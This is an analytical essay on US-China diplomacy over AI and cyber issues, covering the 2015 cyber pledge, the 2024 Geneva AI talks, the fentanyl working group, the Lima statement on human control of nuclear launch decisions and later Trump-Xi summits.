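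CrowdStrike reported that intrusions linked to China rose by 150 per cent in 2024. The figure covers every motive, so ordinary spying could account for much of the rise. In September 2025 Google described Chinese-linked hackers who broke into American law firms and software companies and stayed unnoticed for an average of 393 days. When detection takes that long, any count for 2026 will be too low for at least another year.

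The newest dispute is about copied AI models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models. The same month Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials rejected the accusation.

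Unlike in other cases, the commercial purpose is obvious, since AI companies were allegedly copying a competitor's product. The other terms of the pledge do not fit the case well. The account users may have broken the terms of service, but they received answers that the American companies were selling, so it is doubtful that they stole trade secrets. The accused were also private firms, so China would have broken its promise only if officials knowingly helped them. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors, although their account records are probably the best evidence available.

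### When the pledge stopped working

The promise to hold talks lapsed in 2018, the first year without a round.

Some Chinese hackers held back for a time, but APT10 seems to have carried on throughout. According to Joyce, restraint was weakening from late 2017. The pledge had probably stopped constraining Chinese hackers by the end of 2018. According to Obama, it had never required the United States to change its behaviour.

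Most of the fall in hacking came before the pledge, so at most the pledge helped keep hacking low for about two years. Why that period ended is debatable. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Beijing may never have meant to give up the theft, only to stop getting caught. Another explanation is that Xi saw less reason for restraint as relations with Trump soured. If Joyce's date is right, the 2018 tariffs came too late to have started the pledge's erosion, but the trade investigation had opened in August 2017, and Chinese officials knew it might lead to tariffs.

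It is also debatable whether the pledge is dead. Neither government has withdrawn from it, and the White House was still citing it in 2021, almost six years after the summit. But the two governments have not revived the dialogue that was supposed to review compliance, and there is no sign that anyone still uses the cybercrime hotline.

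## The AI talks promised in 2023

The cybercrime dialogue had still not resumed when Biden and Xi promised talks on AI. After the two met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, Biden told reporters that their governments would restore military contacts, cooperate again against the drug trade and hold talks on AI. Officials met on AI once before Biden left office, and no second session followed. The drug cooperation led to several meetings and new Chinese controls on chemicals, though it faltered in 2025.

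### The wording at Woodside

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks to deal with the risks of advanced AI and to "improve AI safety". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says they agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI".

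The American sentence ties the talks to risk and safety. The Chinese sentence does not specify a subject, and elsewhere in the same document Xi lists AI with climate change as an area where the two countries have common interests. Xi also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked him to lift the sanctions. Based on these published texts, a Chinese official preparing for the talks could reasonably expect to discuss cooperation and American restrictions, while an American official could expect to discuss dangerous AI systems.

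Neither government named a date, an agenda or a lead agency for the talks. The 2015 cyber agreement had been much more specific about its dialogue. Biden also said at the news conference that "our experts" would discuss the risks (Roll Call, *Press Conference*, 2023).

It was unclear who China's experts would be. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan wrote in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) that Chinese leaders had sent mixed messages about which agency should represent China on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had written most of the domestic rules and China's proposal for global AI governance. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit two weeks before Woodside.

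### Six months of preparation

In late January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Bangkok over two days. Afterwards an American official expected the AI talks "sometime in the spring" but had no date, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also promised a first meeting that spring and called the talks a "dialogue mechanism", which implies a series of meetings. In late April Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the first meeting would take place within weeks.

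On a press call four days before the meeting, American officials said they wanted only to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and were not seeking any particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". By then the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China several times in 18 months.

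The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss both subjects the Americans had ruled out. It tried to get the technology restrictions reversed and proposed considering joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

### Who went to Geneva

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the Woodside summit. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

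The foreign ministry could have sent its arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino* infers from the choice of Yang that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, as it did talks on climate change, and put AI safety second. The inference is plausible, and the ministry published its account of the meeting on the blog of Yang's department. Sending a diplomat may also have let Beijing avoid choosing between the internet regulator and the science ministry.

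Several later writers blame the choice of delegates for the poor results. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting "a mismatch" for the same reason.

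The lists of participants make the contrast look less sharp. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce ran both the export controls and the new US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. Neither government said which offices within these bodies its officials came from.

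Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) finds that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and says generalists ran the channel. This assessment fits the published information better, at least for the leaders of the two delegations. Outsiders don't have the names of the delegations' staff, so they can't tell which side had more technical knowledge.

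### What each side raised

The governments published separate accounts the next day, and each included a complaint. The Americans had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Their spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs guessed that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, issues that American officials often raise and that would appeal to voters in an election year.

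China protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the official English summary. Chinese delegates also argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The American statement refers only to building "global consensus".

Two years later, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gave a less diplomatic account. Four people who attended the talks recalled that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Their complaints suggest that they were on the American side. They also recalled that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, although officials had told reporters to expect nothing in particular.

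Sullivan, quoted in the same article, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, because the US government was asking them to worry about powerful AI while trying to keep them from buying the chips needed to build it.

Chinese experts also doubted American intentions. Geopolitechs reports that in several months of expert discussions, the Americans were most concerned about whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead in regulation, since its companies had to undergo safety evaluations while the US Congress had passed no comparable law. They also doubted that Biden's executive order on AI would survive the election, and Trump revoked it on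 his first day back in office.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or agreed result. The Chinese account published by Geopolitechs records only that both sides recognised opportunities and risks in AI and remained committed to what their presidents had agreed. The presidents had promised talks at Woodside, so holding them met the literal wording of that promise. Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, thought the real test would be whether the talks continued, according to the newsletter *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*.

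### The second round

In June the American ambassador for cyberspace, Nathaniel Fick, said that Washington wanted to continue the talks. The subject came up again when Sullivan met Wang Yi outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese account, printed with the American one in *Readouts of Wang Yi* (Zichen, 2024), the two men agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". The American account mentions only "progress and next steps" on several Woodside commitments, including AI safety.

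It is therefore better to describe the second round as a promise that Beijing announced and Washington did not contradict. Oddly, Beijing announced another meeting even though its delegates had supposedly dismissed the subject. Perhaps it valued the dialogue as a place to object to chip controls, or as evidence of a stable relationship. The announcement also committed Beijing to very little, since "an appropriate time" sets no date.

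In the same sentence of its account, China also said that regional military commanders would hold a video call, which they did that September. Officials never held the second round of AI talks. Biden and Xi could still agree on something about AI without the dialogue, as they did in their November statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Biden left office in January 2025.

Trump's administration held no official AI dialogue with China until September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks. That July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing a Reuters report, described the planned session as the first of Trump's presidency.

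### Why the talks stopped

The American election is the most obvious explanation. A week after Geneva, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan told reporters in Beijing that he had not discussed the election with Xi or Wang, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Chinese officials could still have decided privately to wait for the result, and after Trump won in November they had little reason to negotiate with an administration that would leave office in ten weeks.

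But the vote came almost six months after the Geneva talks. Military officials from the two countries held both the commanders' call and their annual policy talks in September, at the height of the campaign. The election explains the lack of further AI talks after November much better than it explains the lack of them before.

The meeting went badly because of US chip controls. Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal, in which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The controls had been in force for more than a year when Xi agreed to the talks at Woodside, so they did not make talks impossible. But Washington's refusal to discuss easing them removed Beijing's main reason to return. In December 2024 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again by limiting sales of advanced memory chips.

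The two governments' differing aims were a more basic problem than their choice of delegates. American officials wanted to discuss what the most capable models might do, while Chinese officials wanted access to technology and a say in global rules. Better-qualified delegates could have had a more useful conversation about testing models, but they would not have had the authority to change either government's aims.

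The Asia Society stresses that the institutions behind the talks were weak. Neither country had an agency that could both test advanced models and decide what to do about the results. The American side of the dialogue depended on a few White House staff and a State Department post that ended with the change of president. This explanation fits 2025 well, when no office in Washington was responsible for asking Beijing for a meeting date.

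The AI delegates also left Geneva with no shared task. They had only exchanged views and complaints, whereas the first session of the cybercrime dialogue had given officials work to finish before the second, so the second had a purpose. When months passed without another round of AI talks, neither side had a missed deadline or unfinished work to be embarrassed about. That probably made it easier for the election and the dispute over chips to end the talks.

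### The counternarcotics working group

The drug promise had a better start. China had suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022, along with the military contacts. By then fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that Mexican gangs made largely from Chinese chemicals, was killing large numbers of Americans. At Woodside both governments announced a working group, and Biden said they would act to reduce the flow of precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug.

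The counternarcotics working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024, eleven weeks later. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Counternarcotics Working Group* (2024) lists American delegates from the Justice, Homeland Security, State and Treasury departments, including the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration. Officials from both countries also met regularly between the formal sessions.

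China had already acted by the time of that first meeting. Immediately after the summit, it warned its chemical companies that it would enforce the law on precursors. American officials said that Chinese authorities had shut down companies and blocked payment accounts, their first such action against precursor sellers since 2017. China also reported 145 incidents to an international database of suspicious shipments, after almost three years without reporting any. These claims came from officials who were promoting Biden's agreement, but they were specific, and other governments could see the reports in the database.

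Senior officials met again in Washington on 31 July 2024. Less than a week later, China announced controls on three fentanyl precursors from 1 September. The timing suggests that the working group mattered, but it was not the only influence. The United Nations had put the same three chemicals under international control in 2022, and China, a party to the relevant treaty, was late in adopting the controls.

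The effect on drug deaths is harder to establish. Overdose deaths in the United States fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, but the fall began in mid-2023, before the presidents met. Commercial hacking had also begun to decline before the 2015 agreement. Some of the later decline in deaths may be due to Chinese enforcement, and some to wider use of overdose treatments or changes in the drug market.

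In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods because of fentanyl, and he doubled it in March. Chinese officials said the tariffs damaged cooperation, and the group's regular meetings appear to have lapsed for much of the year. China nonetheless began controlling two more precursors that July, both of which the United Nations had listed the year before. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October, Trump halved the tariff, and China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. Drug enforcement was on the list of results again in September 2026.

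### Why the results differed

The presidents wanted the drug group to change what chemical companies did, while on AI they had promised only to talk. A fair way to compare the two is to ask why the drug talks led to something more and the AI talks did not.

Part of the explanation is that American drug officials knew exactly what to ask for. They first asked China to send a warning notice to its chemical industry, then to act against companies the officials could name, improve labelling, and check who was buying. China could say yes or no to each request, and the Americans could see whether it had complied. The Americans at the AI talks in Geneva had no equivalent list. Methods for testing advanced models were at an early stage, and there was no agreed threshold at which a model became dangerous, so it is hard to say what they could have asked China to do the following month.

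The agencies in the drug group also already had the powers they needed. Chinese police could arrest a chemical seller under existing law, and a UN treaty already listed many of the substances. But on AI, the White House relied largely on voluntary promises from companies, so the American delegates could not have committed the leading developers to much.

Washington also gave something in return for help with drugs. The day after Woodside, the Commerce Department removed the Chinese police ministry's forensic science institute from its trade blacklist. Beijing had described the listing as an obstacle to cooperation. Removing it was a small concession for a president facing 100,000 overdose deaths a year. Easing chip controls would have been a much larger one, since American officials believed the controls protected a military and technological lead. They may have been right to refuse, but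 they then offered Beijing little beyond the talks themselves.

China also had less to lose from acting on chemicals than from limiting AI. Closing some small chemical exporters did not threaten any major industry, and it earned goodwill in Washington. Limiting advanced AI at the request of the United States, China's main competitor, would have affected a technology that Xi considered central to the country's development.

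Beijing could also withdraw its help with drugs when relations soured, as it had in 2022, and the 2025 tariffs strained that cooperation again. It recovered because Trump still wanted fewer drug precursors and Xi still wanted lower tariffs. In 2025 neither had a comparable reason to ask for another AI meeting like the one in Geneva.

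## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the American election. The AI talks they had promised at Woodside had produced only one meeting, but in Lima they agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before.

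### The sentence in English and Chinese

According to the White House account, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The Chinese text, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It literally means that human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons "should" continue. These versions match much more closely than the two accounts of the Woodside promise on AI talks.

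None of them mentions AI in the nuclear clause. The surrounding text, which is about AI, makes the connection, and in Chinese the clause ends a long sentence on AI governance.

The White House also reported that the presidents wanted military AI developed in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omitted this from its main account, but less than four hours after updating that account, it posted *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes it. China had been using a similar phrase since 2023, when it urged all countries, and major powers in particular, to be "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) with military AI. It recalls that proposal in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. The nuclear sentence follows American policy, so the negotiators may have traded one side's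 phrase for the other's, though neither government has described the bargaining.

The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. Read naturally, it rules out a computer deciding on its own to launch missiles. It doesn't say whether AI may detect an attack, choose targets or advise the leader, or whether an order given in advance counts as a human decision. For example, a leader could order a system to fire if an enemy destroyed the capital, and then claim to have made the decision when giving that order. Written evidence to the UK Parliament calls the use of AI in such advance arrangements "extremely dangerous" because they raise the risk of a launch by accident or because events were misread.

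### How AI could shape a human decision

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications that a government uses to watch for an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Satellites and radars look for missiles. Officers judge whether a warning is real, and advisers brief the leader on the options. If the leader orders a strike, the order is sent with codes that prove it is genuine, and crews carry it out. The Lima sentence applies to the leader's decision to order a strike.

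According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, a US president could have only about ten minutes to decide.

Suppose that a warning centre uses AI to combine satellite and radar data. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Suppose also that, during a tense period, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. Over a million such days, the system would detect nearly all of the 10 real attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have about a 9 per cent chance of being real.

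The two presidents agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president could keep to that agreement and still start a nuclear war over what was probably a false alarm. For example, an AI warning system might report an attack and display "99 per cent" because its designers chose to show the detection rate, which is the share of real attacks it detects, rather than the probability that this attack is real. A second AI system might rank three possible strikes but leave out the option of waiting, because its developers trained it on exercises in which the attack was always real. A third might shorten the duty officers' doubts to half a line. The president could then read all this and order the top-ranked strike.

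The weaknesses are realistic, although the numbers are invented and a well-run warning centre would have other sensors and sceptical staff. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that developers have little data for training or testing such systems, and that an enemy could tamper with that data. People under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

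In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a promise limited to "the decision to use nuclear weapons" would not have covered his job. A government could replace such officers with software and still say that it was keeping its word.

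AI could also make warning systems safer by filtering out false alarms and giving leaders more time to think. The United States, Britain and France want to keep the option of using it this way. The Lima sentence allows dangerous uses as well as helpful ones.

### Where the sentence came from

The American commitment dates from 2022 and was broader than the 2024 statement. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises these three, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. In the paper, the three countries undertook to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, which they called long-standing policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear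 Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear doctrine, uses almost the same wording for the president's decisions to start and stop using the weapons, with a human "in the loop".

The word "informing" matters because, on a natural reading, it would cover the officer who checks a warning and the adviser who prepares the options. The warning centre in the example above would then at least have needed a person involved at each important step. The formula sets no standard for how much that person must understand or how freely they can overrule the machine, but it covers much of what the Lima sentence leaves out.

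On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, asked China and Russia to make a similar commitment. According to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia, Dean thought this would be welcome among the "P5", the same five nuclear powers. But he described the commitment more narrowly than the 2022 texts had. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that the decision "would only be made by a human being", which is close to what China accepted six months later.

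In September 2024, before the statement, China declined to join a broader, non-binding text at a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the text, which included human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI* (2024) also reported that China did not join.

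In Lima a reporter asked Jake Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. The two texts suggest that China's position need not have changed, since it could reject the Seoul wording, which referred to "all actions", and still accept a sentence about the decision alone. The setting may have mattered too, because the Seoul text covered many other subjects and China had not negotiated it bilaterally with Washington. Both explanations are compatible with the year or more that the negotiations reportedly took.

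### The arms control talks that stopped

While negotiating the sentence, the two governments failed to sustain broader talks on nuclear weapons. On 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, officials met in Washington for their first formal arms control talks in almost five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its growing arsenal and to discuss practical ways to reduce the risk of war. The following spring, American officials complained that Beijing had not responded substantively to their proposals.

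On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China had put off discussing a new round of talks. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had damaged the political atmosphere.

Beijing had other reasons to be reluctant. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its stockpile. Chinese officials have long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first, and disclosing more about a small arsenal could make it easier to attack. US arms sales to Taiwan were a real grievance, but they also gave Beijing an excuse to leave talks from which it expected little.

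The Lima sentence avoided this problem because it does not limit the number of weapons or require disclosure. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from "nuclear risk reduction", meaning practices that help avoid mistakes. He classed the Lima sentence as risk reduction and avoided predicting further steps. The arms control talks stayed suspended for the rest of Biden's term.

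### American law and Chinese papers

The principle of human control was already US policy. Rules accompanying an October 2024 national security memorandum forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions the memorandum as background to the Lima agreement. The principle appeared in law in December 2024, when Biden signed the annual defence act, which deals with AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638.

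The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the main sentence, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Unlike the Lima sentence, these terms also cover the stage after the decision, when crews receive and execute the order.

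Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the US provision on AI and nuclear weapons, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode presents this as a strength because AI could improve the information a president receives. It also means that Congress did not write the 2022 promise about "informing" decisions into the law.

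Section 1638 has modest legal force. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the section under the heading "Sense of Congress", which means an expression of opinion, although the text states a policy. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) notes that Biden and Xi had agreed on the same policy in Lima. The provision probably did not result from the summit, because Congress had been working on the defence bill for most of the year.

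China has no publicly known equivalent law and publishes no document like the Nuclear Posture Review. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, it said that humans must always bear final responsibility and that people should control "relevant weapon systems". That principle does not single out nuclear weapons or specify which systems are relevant. China also warned major powers against using AI to seek absolute military superiority, a familiar Chinese criticism of the United States. The submission is consistent with the Lima sentence but adds nothing that an outsider could check.

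Britain has continued to restate its own version of the commitment. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament, defence minister Pollard (2026) promises "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems. This promise, too, does not rule out AI in the systems that supply the information.

### The votes at the United Nations

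A year after Lima, other countries tried to broaden the principle. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that quotes the Lima sentence and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It demands human control and oversight of the entire command, control and communications system. It also asks nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines showing how they will put this into practice, and to report on them voluntarily to international forums.

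According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No country with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France thought the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first. None of these objections was to human control itself. The United States and China did not break their Lima promise by declining to support a wider one. Both seem content with a rule that covers only the final decision and leaves the rest of the system to them.

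The resolution attributes the broader promise about "informing and executing" decisions to France and Britain. It mentions the United States only in connection with the narrower Lima sentence, even though the United States had made the broader promise with France and Britain in 2022.

In November 2025 the Trump administration also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

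### Whether Trump's administration has repeated it

Sullivan said in Lima that Biden's team had received no assurances from the incoming administration about the AI agreement or anything else. The second Trump administration has not disowned the statement, but it does not appear to have repeated it jointly with China. Section 1638 remains law, and the text the United States voted against at the United Nations was broader than the Lima statement. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary described an understanding on military AI that covers a wider range of decisions, but no published text connects it to Lima.

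Neither government is known to have contradicted the Lima promise or built on it since January 2025. The promise did not require them to meet. Outsiders have no evidence that either has let software decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they would be unlikely to have any if one had.

### The 1998 promise on targeting

The two countries had made a nuclear promise of this kind before. On 27 June 1998, at a summit in Beijing, Clinton and Jiang announced that they would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. As a result, a missile launched by accident would probably not hit a city in the other country. Clinton had made a similar arrangement with Russia in 1994.

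The promise was almost impossible to check. A missile's target is a set of data in its guidance system, which no satellite can see. Crews can also change the target quickly, in seconds for the main American land-based missile. A government that had kept the promise for years could therefore abandon it at the start of a war without warning.

The United States seems to have kept to the policy. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense called its day-to-day aiming of strategic forces at the open ocean a "longstanding practice", and the United States, Britain and France stated in their joint paper that they did not target any other state's territory. China still listed the 1998 declaration among its achievements in a 2005 white paper on arms control. But the United States had begun aiming its missiles at the ocean before it made the promise to China, so the practice did not result from the promise.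 Over the same years both governments kept preparing for a possible nuclear war with each other, and China greatly enlarged its arsenal.

The Lima promise would be harder to reverse quickly. A government that wanted a computer to decide on a launch would have to design the system, connect it to its forces and test it, which would probably take years. If both governments stayed away from such systems in peacetime, neither could easily build one during a crisis. The Lima promise is therefore more useful than the 1998 one if both governments are keeping it, but that is just as hard to check.

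### What the sentence is worth

In the 2024 statement, both presidents appear to have promised only what they would have done anyway. The best argument for this came from Sullivan. Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The United States had made a broader commitment two years earlier. Chinese leaders have always kept tight personal control of their nuclear weapons, and since 1964 China has promised never to use them first, which gives it less need for an automatic launch.

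Beijing's slowness to agree counts somewhat against this view. Chinese officials may have worried that a first promise would lead to demands for inspection or for a wider rule, which a majority of the General Assembly requested a year later. RSIS similarly infers from the nuclear powers' votes in 2025 that governments resist even non-binding texts because such texts create expectations. But Beijing, knowing that Washington wanted the statement, could also have delayed in the hope of getting something in return. The delay shows that the sentence had some bargaining value, but it is weaker evidence that the sentence limited anything China planned to do.

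The sentence has had a modest effect as a public norm. The General Assembly quoted it within 13 months, and anyone in either country who argues against automating a launch can now cite their own president. Announcing an automatic system would also embarrass China more than it would have before 2024.

Sullivan also hoped the statement would become a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety. "You need to start somewhere," he said. The statement has produced little so far. Like the Geneva talks, it set no task for officials, such as agreeing on which warning systems need a human check.

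The greatest pressure to use AI is in the parts of nuclear command that the sentence doesn't cover. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. A country that plans to do this has only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, so software that judges faster will be attractive. The United States can also launch under attack, though according to the 2022 review it does not rely on that ability. Both governments could keep the Lima promise to the letter while their leaders rely more and more on AI to judge whether an attack has begun.

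## The AI promises of 2025 and 2026

The sentence on nuclear weapons was the last thing Biden and Xi agreed on about AI. Trump and Xi then met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. At the first meeting, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries might work together. The firmest written commitments came from the third, in Washington in September 2026, when the two governments published almost matching terms. After the fourth, the US Treasury secretary announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation.

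### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to agree on a truce in their trade war. According to the Chinese readout, Xi saw good prospects for working together on AI, as well as on illegal immigration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet, published two days later, covered rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl and tariffs but not AI. Xi's remark included no proposal for a meeting, so it committed neither government to anything.

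The important technology decisions at Busan concerned trade. The United States suspended, for a year, a rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In December Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

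At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegates asked for looser technology controls and got none. By the end of 2025, before any new talks on AI began, the United States had loosened some of its controls on chips. Neither government described this as a trade for talks, but it removed one of Beijing's reasons for staying away.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promises results for workers, farmers and industry in its title, and opens with the general relationship and Xi's return visit in the autumn. These opening points do not include AI, so the commitment rests mainly on the Chinese announcement.

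The two governments were quarrelling about technology before the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several American actions from that period. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and the White House had made its accusation about copied AI models. Washington also sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and Beijing then ordered its companies not to comply.

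Experts disagreed about the summit's value. A Fudan University commentary (2026), published ten days after Trump left, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from Stanford University, was more doubtful, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

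Officials took four months to hold the first talks. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected that in September Trump and Xi would discuss the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property, which was an American complaint.

According to an Asia Times summary, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. This explanation flatters Beijing and doesn't fit the dates, since China had announced the dialogue two months before the conference.

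### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September, six days before Xi and Trump met at the White House, CNN reported that an AI error had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

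*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work.

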